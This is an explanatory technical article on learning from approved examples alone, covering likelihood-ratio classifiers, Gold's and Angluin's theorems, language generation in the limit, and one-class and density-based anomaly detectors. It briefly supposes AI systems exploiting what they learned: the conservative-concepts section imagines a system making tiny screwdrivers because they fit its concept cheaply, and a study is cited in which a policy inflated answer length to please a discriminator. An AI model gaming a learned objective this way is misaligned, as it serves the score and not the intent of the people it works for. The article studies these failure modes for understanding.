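# Learning from approved examples alone, and the unintended preferences it produces

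## What a set of approved examples leaves undecided

Learning from approved examples alone is a form of machine learning in which a system receives only examples of what its builders want. The textbook way to teach a program to sort things into two groups, such as sound and faulty machine parts, is to give it labeled examples of both. Many systems in use get examples of only one group, including detectors for faults and fraud, filters that pick web pages for training language models, and language models that learn to answer questions by imitating approved answers.

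Approved examples share features other than the quality that got them approved. A thousand good answers by the same few writers will be mostly correct, but they may also be mostly long and mostly about subjects those writers know. Training on them can produce a system that ranks long answers above short ones, and nothing in the data contradicts that ranking. This ranking is an unintended preference, where "preference" means only the order in which a scoring rule or a trained model places outputs, not a mental state.

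### Why the bad examples are missing

Sometimes there are hardly any examples of what to reject. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) reports that nearly all factory products have no defects, and that images of defects are expensive to gather and even more expensive to annotate. Many inspection systems therefore learn what a good part looks like and flag departures from it. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out that anomalies are also very diverse, so the labeled ones, if there are any, usually don't cover all the ways of being abnormal.

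In other settings, bad examples are plentiful but nobody records them. Copying a chatbot's answer into a document is evidence that the user was satisfied, but if the user only reads the answer and moves on, nobody can tell what they thought of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that people often find a response useful without copying it, so a system that treats every uncopied answer as rejected will label good answers as bad. Explicit ratings would remove the ambiguity, but they interrupt the user and are expensive to collect at scale.

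Few of the tasks people give language models have an answer that a program can check. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one response, which is to learn from demonstrations (approved answers or action sequences to imitate) instead of from judgments on pairs of answers. A demonstration shows one acceptable way to do a task, but not which changes would have made it unacceptable.

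### Terms and families of method

The approved examples form the *exemplar set*. A training objective is *positive-only* if these examples are its only labeled data. A *classifier* is a function that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a given group. The *density* of a distribution at an item measures how much probability the distribution puts there. When items come in a few distinct kinds, the density is the share of each kind. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image or a text, so that a program can compute distances between items.

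One-class methods use only the exemplars. Ruff and colleagues classify these methods by how they work. Some draw a boundary around the normal data, and some estimate its density. Others learn to compress and reconstruct normal items, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. Another group uses only distance, much like ranking texts or images by their closeness to a few chosen exemplars in an embedding.

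Positive-unlabeled learning adds an *unlabeled pool*, a mix of good and bad items with no record of which is which. Filters for web text have much the same structure. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine in which engineers embed documents from a small curated set and a large web crawl, fit a classifier to tell the two apart, and keep the highest-scoring fraction of the crawl.

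The language model being trained is called the *policy*. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it further to make given answers more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this as one of the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and says it teaches format and the basis of instruction-following. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) calls it the de facto way to learn from demonstrations.

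A *reward model* is a learned function that scores answers, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise that score. Most reward models are trained on human choices between pairs of answers. With only demonstrations, the score can come from a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own outputs. SPIN, a method discussed in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, uses no explicit score and assumes that a demonstration is always better than the model's own answer.

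### The likelihood ratio

Several of these methods train a classifier to separate exemplars from something else, and it is possible to work out exactly what such a classifier learns. Let p_ex be the distribution of the exemplars and p_pool the distribution of the pool. Draw equal numbers from each and train a classifier D to name the source, scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. At any single item x, the part of the average score that depends on D(x) is proportional to

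p_ex(x) · log D(x) + p_pool(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

A classifier flexible enough to set its output separately at every item does best where the derivative is zero, that is, where p_ex(x)/D(x) = p_pool(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D gives

D(x) = p_ex(x) / (p_ex(x) + p_pool(x)).

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks, in which generators are trained against a discriminator, takes this pointwise approach on the condition that both densities are nonzero everywhere. If neither source ever produces some kind of item, the classifier is never trained on such items, and its score for them could be anything.

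In terms of the *likelihood ratio* r(x) = p_ex(x)/p_pool(x), the classifier's output is D = r/(r + 1). D increases with r, so ranking items by D is the same as ranking them by r. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) derives the same relation from Bayes' rule, in a form that also covers samples of unequal size. Having ten pool items per exemplar instead of one would divide the odds D/(1 − D) by ten for every item, which would lower every score but leave the ranking unchanged.

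The formula for r does not include the reason anyone approved the exemplars. The *intended feature*, the property that earned the approval, affects r in the same way as any other property. A property raises the score if it is more common among the exemplars than in the pool, and has no effect if it is equally common in both, however much the builders care about it. Nait Saada and colleagues note that a text filter's top-ranked document therefore need not be the most typical of the curated set, because it has to be both likely in that set and unlikely in the crawl.

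### Correct answers and long answers

Suppose that 90% of the approved answers to some set of questions are correct and 80% are long. In the pool, 60% are correct and 30% are long. Suppose also that length and correctness are independent within each set. The likelihood ratio then splits into one factor per feature, and the natural logarithms add:

- correct: log(0.9/0.6) = +0.405
- incorrect: log(0.1/0.4) = −1.386
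- long: log(0.8/0.3) = +0.981
- short: log(0.2/0.7) = −1.253

The table gives the totals for the four kinds of answer, with a last column for a pool that contains more long answers.

| Answer | Share of exemplars | Share of pool | Log ratio, pool 30% long | Log ratio, pool 80% long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, correct | 0.72 | 0.18 | +1.386 | +0.405 |
| Short, correct | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.847 | +0.405 |
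| Long, wrong | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.405 | −1.386 |
| Short, wrong | 0.02 | 0.28 | −2.639 | −1.386 |

With the original pool, a long wrong answer (−0.405) scores higher than a short correct one (−0.847), even though nine in ten of the exemplars were correct. These are the ideal classifier's scores, so the ranking is not due to a failure of training. Going from short to long adds 2.234 to the score, more than the 1.792 added by going from wrong to correct, because length separates these exemplars from this pool better than correctness does.

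If 80% of the pool's answers are long instead, and nothing else changes, both length terms become log 1, which is zero. The short correct answer rises to +0.405 and the long wrong one falls to −1.386, so the short correct answer now ranks higher. (The two tie when 40% of the pool is long.) If 90% of the pool is long, a long answer gets −0.118 for its length and a short one gets +0.693. Short correct answers then outrank long correct ones, even though long correct answers make up 72% of the exemplars.

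Another option is to drop the pool and score each answer by its density among the exemplars. A long wrong answer then scores 0.08 and a short correct one 0.18, so the short correct answer wins again. Length still counts, since a long correct answer scores four times as high as a short correct one, but it now counts for less than correctness.

The exemplars are the same throughout, and only the *comparison distribution* they are contrasted with has changed. The density score has a comparison distribution too. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, stress that a density exists only relative to some reference distribution, and that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform one. Here the uniform reference gives each of the four kinds of answer a share of 0.25, and dividing every density by 0.25 does not change their order. Scott and Blanchard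 (2009), in *Novelty detection*, show that flagging items of low exemplar density is the optimal rule if the bad items are uniformly distributed, but that it can perform arbitrarily badly if they are not and overlap heavily with the good ones.

Real features are rarely independent and real classifiers are not ideal, so results in practice will probably differ from these exact figures, but the length effect does occur. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) fitted a discriminator of this kind that gave length a positive weight. When they trained a policy against the frozen discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word pieces).

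### Selection, comparison and representation

An *unintended feature* is a property, other than the intended one, that the exemplars share and the system comes to reward or reproduce. Its weight can come from how people selected the exemplars, from the comparison distribution, or from how the system represents items. These sources require different repairs, and it is seldom possible to tell from a ranking alone which one is responsible.

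Selection matters because an unlabeled pool is, in principle, enough. Let α be the share of good items in the pool (the *class prior*), so that p_pool = α·p_good + (1 − α)·p_bad. Dividing by p_good gives

p_pool/p_good = α + (1 − α) · p_bad/p_good.

The left side rises exactly when p_bad/p_good rises, provided the pool contains some bad items. So, as Scott and Blanchard argue, separating good items from a contaminated pool yields the same ranking as separating good from bad, and no one has to label bad items or even know α. This is a strong argument for positive-only training, but it holds only if the exemplars are a fair sample of the good items. In the worked example, 30% of a fair sample of the pool's correct answers would be long, and length would have no weight. Instead, 80% of the exemplars are long, because of the habits of whoever wrote or chose them. The users Wang and colleagues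 describe introduce a similar skew by copying factual answers into their notes but hardly ever copying conversation. Even a fair sample would give length some weight if the pool's good answers were longer than its bad ones. Length would then be evidence of quality, though padding an answer would still not improve it.

The example isolates one source, the choice of comparison pool. This matters in practice because people often choose the pool with little thought, using whatever crawl is available or whatever the policy produces. A pool of the policy's own outputs also changes during training, so a score fitted at the start may keep rewarding a difference that no longer exists.

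A system can only distinguish examples by differences that its representation preserves. If an embedding preserves length and discards correctness, a classifier using it can only sort by length, whatever the approved examples and the pool contain. Ruff and colleagues describe a detector that should accept cats and reject dogs. Compared pixel by pixel, a dog with similar fur can be closer to a given cat than cats of other breeds are. The detector therefore needs a representation that captures whiskers and pupils, and examples of cats alone do not guarantee one.

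Representation causes a further problem for density scores, because a uniform spread is uniform only in a particular set of coordinates. Suppose the system records short answers in three equally common length bands and keeps long answers as one. Each band of short correct answers now holds 0.06 of the exemplars, against 0.08 for long wrong answers, so the long wrong answer again scores higher, although no answer or judgment about an answer has changed. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) treats choosing a representation and choosing a reference distribution as largely the same decision. Asking for a region that holds 95% of the normal data doesn't help either, since *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) notes that infinitely many regions do so. A classifier with a real pool is unaffected by the bands, because splitting a category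 divides its share of the exemplars and its share of the pool equally, so 0.06/0.14 is the same ratio as 0.18/0.42. This does not protect the classifier from an embedding that leaves out correctness.

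## Formal limits on learning a concept from positive examples

In the worked example, length got its weight from the comparison pool, and using a different pool removed that weight. Collecting approved examples without a pool often fails to narrow the possibilities to one concept, even with an endless supply of error-free examples. A *concept* here is a set of items, such as all acceptable answers, and an overly broad concept fits every example that the right one fits. Theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s.

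### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold set up the standard model in 1967. He wanted to know how people or machines could learn a language from its sentences, so he called the concepts "languages", but the items can be anything. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that an item could include a sentence's meaning and context as well as its words.

A learner is any rule that turns the examples so far into a guess from a class of candidate concepts, one of which is the target. It receives an endless sequence of members of the target, in any order and with any repeats, in which every member appears at least once. The learner identifies the target if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It need not detect when it has reached that point. A class is *identifiable in the limit* if one learner identifies every concept in it from every such sequence.

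In a simple example, all answers of the same length count as one item. The candidate concepts are "at most 1 word", "at most 2 words" and so on, plus "any length". Suppose an opponent chooses the examples for any learner that can identify every finite limit. The opponent shows one-word answers until the learner guesses "at most 1 word", then mixes in two-word answers until the learner guesses "at most 2 words", and adds the next length each time the learner guesses the current limit.

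The learner must eventually guess each new finite limit, since otherwise it would fail on a valid sequence for that limit. So every length eventually appears, and the whole sequence is a valid sequence for "any length". But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it never identifies that concept. If it had settled on "any length", the opponent could have stayed at the current limit forever, and the learner would have been wrong.

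Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify a class containing every finite set and at least one infinite set. The proof is the same, except that growing finite pieces of the infinite set replace the length limits. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) notes that this rules out identifying the class of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize.

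Johnson stresses that the theorem covers all learners, including those that prefer simple concepts or treat a long absence as evidence. A learner could decide on a 100-word limit after seeing a thousand answers of 100 words or fewer. The learner would be right for some sequences, but the opponent can always build one where it fails.

Rejected examples solve the problem in this case. The learner guesses "any length" until it sees a rejected answer, and from then on guesses a limit one word below the shortest rejected answer so far. If every length eventually appears with its label, the learner will settle on the correct candidate, whichever one it is.

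### Angluin's tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes are identifiable from positive examples. Each concept L in the class must have a finite subset T, called a *tell-tale*, such that no concept in the class that is a proper subset of L contains T. Once the learner has seen all of T, no concept in the class that is strictly inside L fits the examples.

A single 100-word answer is a tell-tale for "at most 100 words", because no narrower candidate contains it. "Any length" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of answers has a longest member, and if that member has m words, "at most m words" is a narrower candidate that contains the whole set. If we remove "any length" from the candidates, the class becomes identifiable, since the learner can always guess "at most m words", where m is the longest length it has seen. Whether examples can identify a concept therefore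 depends on which rival concepts were ruled out beforehand.

The general learner puts the candidates in a list and guesses the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. Suppose it settles on L when the target is K. Every member of K eventually appears, so K lies inside L. The tell-tale of L has also appeared, so it lies inside K. By Angluin's condition, K can't be a proper subset of L, so K = L. Running this as a program also requires a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale, although Lange and colleagues note that the procedure need not signal when a list is complete.

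### The smallest concept that fits

The usual way to avoid guessing too broadly is to choose the smallest concept that contains all the examples. Suppose a machine measures the length and width of parts, and the acceptable parts are those whose measurements fall in some axis-aligned rectangle (one with sides parallel to the axes). Three approved parts measure (2, 3), (5, 1) and (4, 6). The smallest such rectangle around them runs from 2 to 5 in length and from 1 to 6 in width, and the machine accepts only parts inside it. The true rectangle also contains the three points, so it must contain this smaller one, and the machine never passes a bad part. It will reject some good parts near the edges of the true rectangle, but fewer as more examples push the sides outward.

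This works because the intersection of two overlapping axis-aligned rectangles is also an axis-aligned rectangle. In any class closed under intersection, the intersection of all the candidates that fit the examples is also a candidate, and it lies inside the target.

Now suppose the factory makes two models of the part, so the acceptable region is a union of two rectangles, either of which may be a single point. The approved parts measure (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). One tight candidate is the square from (0, 0) to (2, 2) plus the point (4, 4), and another is the point (0, 0) plus the square from (2, 2) to (4, 4). Neither contains the other, and their intersection is just the three approved parts, which is not a union of two rectangles. The two candidates also have equal area, so the learner can't choose between them by area. If the first is correct and the learner picks the second, it will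 accept a bad part at (3, 3).

Closure under intersection prevents false approvals, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will identify the concept. For example, the length limits together with "any length" are closed under intersection. If the truth is "any length", a learner that always picks the smallest concept that fits the examples will guess one finite limit after another.

Another obstacle is computational. Lange and colleagues describe a class that a program can identify only if it sometimes guesses too broadly along the way. Some concepts in this class are finite or infinite depending on whether a given program ever halts. A learner that never guessed too broadly could be used to decide whether the program halts, which no program can do for every case.

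### The size principle

In Gold's model the examples can come in any order, so the absence of long answers proves nothing. A Bayesian learner can use the absence if it assumes that the examples are random draws from the target concept. Let h be a candidate with |h| members, all equally likely to be drawn. The probability of n independent examples is then

p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n if all n belong to h, and 0 otherwise.

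A smaller concept gives each example it contains a higher probability than a larger concept does, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. This is the *size principle*, introduced by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) applies the Bayesian approach both to deliberate inferences, such as judging which hormone levels are healthy, and to automatic, perceptual ones.

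Suppose answers are limited to either 100 or 400 words, and the learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of 400. Every approved answer so far has at most 100 words. If all permitted lengths are equally likely, each example multiplies the odds in favor of the 100-word limit by 400/100 = 4.

The last two columns of the table use different sampling assumptions. In one, the writers are brief by habit and would keep 90% of their answers within 100 words even if the limit were 400, with the same mix of lengths inside that range. Each example then multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9. In the other, someone picks short answers without regard to the limit and then checks that they are acceptable. Those answers are acceptable under either limit, so the odds don't change.

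| Approved answers seen | Probability of the 100-word limit, uniform draws | Same, brief writers | Same, answers picked without regard to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

If the writers tend to be brief, a learner that assumes their answers were drawn uniformly will need only eight of them to become almost certain of a length limit that may not exist. This is another case of the selection problem, in which the learner mistakes a habit of the people who supplied the examples for part of the concept.

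Random sampling is not enough by itself, either. The formula also specifies how probable each member of a concept is. If those probabilities are unknown and unrestricted, the long answers in a broad concept might be so rare that the examples look like those from a narrow one for an arbitrarily long time.

### Conservative concepts

In 2016, AI alignment researchers proposed training systems to learn *conservative concepts*, which are reasonably simple but classify as few things as possible as positive. They were worried about systems that search for anything that fits a learned concept. A system trained on thousands of examples of screwdrivers and of other objects might learn a simple concept that also covers extremely tiny screwdrivers, and then make those because they are cheap. The concept also has to be reasonably simple because the narrowest possible one would contain only the exact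 objects in the training set, and the system could never make a new one.

A tight boundary can exclude errors nobody thought to list. Suppose a system is learning to make a burrito. Labeled examples of burritos poisoned with one toxin may not teach it to avoid another. If all the approved burritos are free of poison, a tight enough boundary might exclude both toxins. The system would have to draw this boundary around the burritos themselves, not images of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

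The drawback is that accidental features of the exemplars become requirements. If all the approved answers have between 300 and 900 words, the smallest box around them excludes a correct answer of 50 words. Even features with no systematic skew cause good items to be rejected when there are many of them. Suppose the system records 100 independent, continuously varying features and accepts an item only if each one falls within the range of 99 exemplars drawn fairly from the good items. On any one feature, a new good item is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it falls outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so it passes with probability 0.98. It passes on all 100 features with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the system rejects about 87% of good items. With 999 exemplars, it rejects about 18%. With 99 exemplars but only two features, it rejects about 4%.

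More exemplars shrink these chance gaps, but they don't remove the 300-word minimum if the same writers keep supplying answers in the same style. Someone has to decide which features the boundary may use, and that takes knowledge the exemplars don't contain.

Christiano (2016) objected that the proposal conflates two problems. In the first, the system has to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intended, and Christiano saw little hope for that. In the second, a burrito is whatever some checking procedure would accept given enough time, and the system only has to avoid mistakes about the procedure's verdict. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn in the second problem, a system trained to pass the check could already use that concept to score well, with no special work on conservatism. The objection seems right about the second problem. In the first, a tight boundary can still reduce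 false approvals, but only if the system's features separate good items from bad ones.

### Generating good items and detecting bad ones

A system that writes answers only needs to keep producing acceptable ones, which it may be able to do without knowing the whole set. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's setup but changes the task. After each example, the algorithm outputs an item it has not yet seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target concept. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every list of infinite concepts, including lists for which no learner can always identify the target.

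*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) discusses the method of generating from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples. This method can fail because that candidate may be too broad, and then no example will ever refute it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead looks for candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. It generates from the last of these among the candidates it has considered so far.

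Eventually the examples refute every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the target, so the target itself meets the test. Any later candidate that meets it must lie inside the target, so its members are valid outputs. (The algorithm can't compare two infinite sets in full, so it compares longer and longer finite portions of them.)

An algorithm can meet this standard without covering the whole target. The list might include concepts such as "these thousand short correct answers, plus all long correct answers". If the algorithm generated from one such concept after another, every new answer would be correct and long. It would meet the standard but have an unintended preference for length. Requiring the outputs to cover the target as well makes the task harder, in some versions as hard as identification.

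Four follow-up papers from 2026 vary the standard of success or the learner's resources. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* studies breadth using measures of density. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* limits what the learner can store, and describes concurrent work by Flammarion and colleagues on the tradeoff between memory and how much of the target the learner captures. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* considers generators that never entirely stop making errors, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* studies how often errors occur.

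Checking a generator is harder than building one. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements a language model produces. A detector sees examples from K, can test whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually settle on the right answer to whether all of G is in K. They proved that a detector exists for a class of concepts exactly when the class is identifiable in the limit.

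For one half of the proof, suppose that a learner can identify K. The detector then checks more and more of G against the learner's current guess. For the other half, suppose that a detector exists. The learner runs it on each candidate in turn, as if that candidate were the model's output. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that omits part of K, and the detector eventually flags any that goes beyond K. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests.

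Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the class whose concepts are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, but they are mistaken that no detector exists for it. The number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any concept in the class that contains i contains all its multiples. A learner can guess the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor, so a detector exists by their own theorem. The theorem is unaffected, and the class of length limits plus "any length" would correctly illustrate the difficulty.

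Detection is possible for every list of concepts when errors are labeled. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement in G labeled "false", and otherwise reports none. The authors take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but the support is fairly weak because the proof assumes that every possible statement, true or false, eventually arrives with a correct label. They leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector would need.

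### What the theorems imply for practical learners

Johnson argues that Gold's criterion is a poor model of how children learn, and much of the argument applies to machine learning. The criterion requires the learner to succeed on any order of examples, even one chosen by an opponent. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no problems for actual calculators. A network's ordinary training data may never include the sequences that would make it fail in theory, and the network may only need to get close to the target.

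The criterion is also very lenient, because it sets no deadline. A detector could call each statement false until it appears among the examples. This rule is right in the limit for every statement, but useless in practice. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a learner can identify any set of answers by memorizing the examples. The impossibility results therefore depend on infinite sets, while practical systems have to generalize from a tiny fraction of a finite one. With a deadline, the limits are stricter than in Gold's theorem. Johnson shows that no learner can guarantee being right after n examples, even with only two overlapping concepts to choose between, because the first n examples can all come from the overlap.

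Practical learners succeed because they have built-in assumptions. A network's architecture, its earlier training and the way it represents items all favor some concepts over others. Estimating the share of good items in an unlabeled pool, or inferring a reward from demonstrations, requires similar assumptions. If the assumptions favor the intended feature, a few approved examples may be enough. If they favor length, more approved examples can show that the learned concept excludes good answers, but not that it includes bad ones. For example, a single approved short answer refutes "only long answers are acceptable", but no number of approved answers can refute "an answer is acceptable if it is correct or long".

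## One-class boundaries and density scores

The rectangle around the approved machine parts was a simple one-class boundary. Practical detectors use curved boundaries, leave a few approved examples outside by design, and often learn their own features. They still need a rule for measuring how close a new item is to the approved ones, and that rule determines which shared features count.

### The one-class support vector machine

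Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to find a simple region that a new normal item falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, represents each item x as a vector φ(x) and looks for a flat surface that separates the exemplars from the origin by as wide a gap as possible. For n exemplars it solves

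minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) · Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every exemplar i.

Here w sets the direction of the surface, ρ is the minimum score an item needs to pass, and ξᵢ is how far exemplar i falls short of ρ. The detector flags a new item x as an anomaly if w·φ(x) < ρ.

The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, controls how many exemplars fall outside the boundary. If we hold w fixed and raise ρ a little, the −ρ term improves the objective by that amount, while each exemplar on or outside the boundary worsens it by 1/(νn) of that amount. The best ρ therefore leaves at least νn exemplars on or outside the boundary, and at most νn strictly outside it. With 1,000 approved items and ν = 0.05, up to 50 end up outside, even if all 1,000 are flawless. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes ν as a way to incorporate a prior belief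 about the share of outliers in the training data. If there are no real outliers, the excluded exemplars will be the ones least like the rest. For example, if only 40 of the 1,000 approved answers are short, those 40 may be excluded.

In practice the program uses a kernel k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), which measures similarity, without computing φ itself. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2s²)) with a chosen width s. The score of a new item x is Σ αᵢ·k(xᵢ, x), where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νn). At ν = 1 every exemplar has the same weight, and the score is, up to a constant factor, an ordinary density estimate that puts a small bump on each exemplar and adds the bumps.

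According to the *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025), one-class support vector machines are attractive because they learn a boundary without strong assumptions about the distribution. They still rely on a measure of distance between examples, so the scale of each feature matters. If brightness varies over 200 units and scratch length over 2, a detector using the raw numbers will respond almost entirely to brightness.

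### The smallest enclosing sphere

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004) presented in *Support Vector Data Description*, replaces the flat surface with a sphere of center c and radius R:

minimize R² + (1/(νn)) · Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every exemplar i.

Chang, Lee and Lin write C for the factor 1/(νn). If C is greater than 1, leaving even one exemplar outside the sphere adds more to the objective being minimized than enlarging the sphere to include it, so the sphere encloses them all.

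Suppose the approved parts are 10, 11, 12 and 20 mm long, and the detector uses length directly. The smallest "sphere" around them is the interval from 10 to 20, with its center at 15. A 15 mm part gets the best score, although the nearest approved part differs from it by 3 mm.

A Gaussian kernel can correct this. The squared distance from the center becomes a constant minus 2·Σ αᵢ·k(xᵢ, x), so the detector ranks items by their weighted similarity to the exemplars, as the one-class support vector machine does. With a kernel width of 1 mm, a 15 mm part has a weighted similarity of about 0.004, below the boundary of 0.36, so the detector rejects it. With a width of 100 mm, the boundary returns to roughly the single interval from 10 to 20 mm, and the part passes. The four approved lengths don't determine which width is right.

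### Deep SVDD and collapse

Both methods depend on features that someone has chosen. Deep SVDD, introduced by Ruff and colleagues, trains a neural network φ with weights W to produce the features, by minimizing

(1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) · Σ ‖W_ℓ‖².

The first term is the average squared distance of the exemplars from a center c. The second, called weight decay, penalizes large weights in each layer ℓ. The idea is that the network must extract what the exemplars have in common to bring them all close to c. A new item's anomaly score is its squared distance from c. Another version keeps the radius and ν.

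But it can also do so by ignoring its input. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input. If training can also move c, it can put c at that output, which makes the loss exactly zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. To prevent it, they fix c before training, at the average output of the untrained network on some of the data. Deep SVDD networks also leave out bias terms, the constants that many networks add in each layer, because training could otherwise set a layer's weights to zero and use its constants to produce c for every input. They also avoid activation functions with an upper limit, which can act as constants once they reach it.

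These precautions rule out a network that gives the same output for every input, but the output can still fail to depend on the intended feature. Suppose a one-output network computes w₁·brightness + w₂·scratch length, with c = 1, and every approved part has brightness 1 and scratch length 0. The average squared distance from c is (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂. A small amount of weight decay drives w₂ to zero and leaves w₁ close to 1. A badly scratched part then scores about 0, the same as a sound one, while a sound part photographed at half brightness scores about 0.25.

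Real networks use the same filters for many patterns rather than a separate weight for scratches, so a scratch usually changes the output somewhat. How well the method detects anomalies depends on the data. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal item, so 0.5 is chance. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) lists an average AUC of 0.93 for Deep SVDD on small pictures of clothing, with one type of garment as normal and the others as anomalies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the average is only 0.65.

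### Density scores and the house numbers

From 2018 on, several groups found that deep generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images. These models can assign a density to a whole image, so they had seemed well suited to flagging unfamiliar images by their low density.

A toy case shows how this can happen without any error in the model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the exemplars these numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A new kind of image has the same mean but half the standard deviation, so its variance is 0.25. Its average log density under the exemplar distribution is then ½ · 3,072 · 0.75 = 1,152 higher than that of the exemplars, because its numbers stay closer to the mean. Low-contrast images would therefore score as more typical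 than the exemplars themselves.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues measured a similar effect in a kernel density estimator trained on handwritten digits. When the anomalies were digits distorted by a glass-like blur, its AUC was 0.08, so it nearly always rated a blurred digit as more normal than a clean one. They show that in high dimensions this estimator approximately measures distance to the average training example. Blurring probably moves a digit closer to that average.

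One remedy is a typicality test, which flags items whose log density is far above or below the exemplars' average. In the toy case, nearly all the exemplars are about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the mean, while the low-contrast images are only about 28 units from it, so the test would flag them.

### Changing the coordinates

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh argue that neither approach is reliable even when the density is known exactly. They start from a principle: with unlimited data, whether an item is abnormal should not depend on how someone chose to record it. If an invertible function f converts one record into another, both contain the same information. The density doesn't respect this principle. For a single measurement, the change-of-variables formula is

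p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|.

Converting x to f(x) preserves the probability in a small interval around x but multiplies the interval's width by |f′(x)|, so the density is divided by |f′(x)|. With several measurements, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(x).

Suppose a factory's approved nozzles have inner radii r between 0 and 1 mm, with probability density 2r, so wide ones are more common. One inspector records the radius and another the cross-sectional area, which is proportional to r². A third records the flow rate at a fixed pressure, which is proportional to r⁴ when the flow is slow and smooth. Each inspector scales the measurements so that the largest possible value is 1, then flags the 5% of nozzles whose measurements have the lowest probability density.

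| Measurement | Density in general | At r = 0.2 | At r = 0.9 | Nozzles flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radius, r | 2r | 0.40 | 1.80 | r below 0.224 |
| Area, r² | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no basis for choosing |
| Flow rate, r⁴ | 1/(2r²) | 12.50 | 0.62 | r above 0.975 |

The inspectors have the same nozzles and know the density exactly, but the first rejects the narrowest nozzles and the third rejects the widest.

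The area is one map that makes the density uniform. For any single measurement with a positive density, the cumulative distribution function is such a map, and here it is r². With several measurements, one can apply the cumulative distribution function of the first, then that of the second given the first, and so on. The result is uniform over a cube, where every item has density 1, so a density threshold can't separate any items and a typicality test passes them all.

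The flow rate is an example of a map that imposes a chosen ranking. Take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and replace the measurement x with

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p_old(t)/s(t) dt.

The derivative of f is p_old/s, so the new density is p_old/(p_old/s) = s. Choosing s = 1/(2r²) for the nozzles gives f(r) = ∫₀ʳ 4t³ dt = r⁴, which is the flow rate. If an item has many measurements, changing just one of them this way can produce any ranking.

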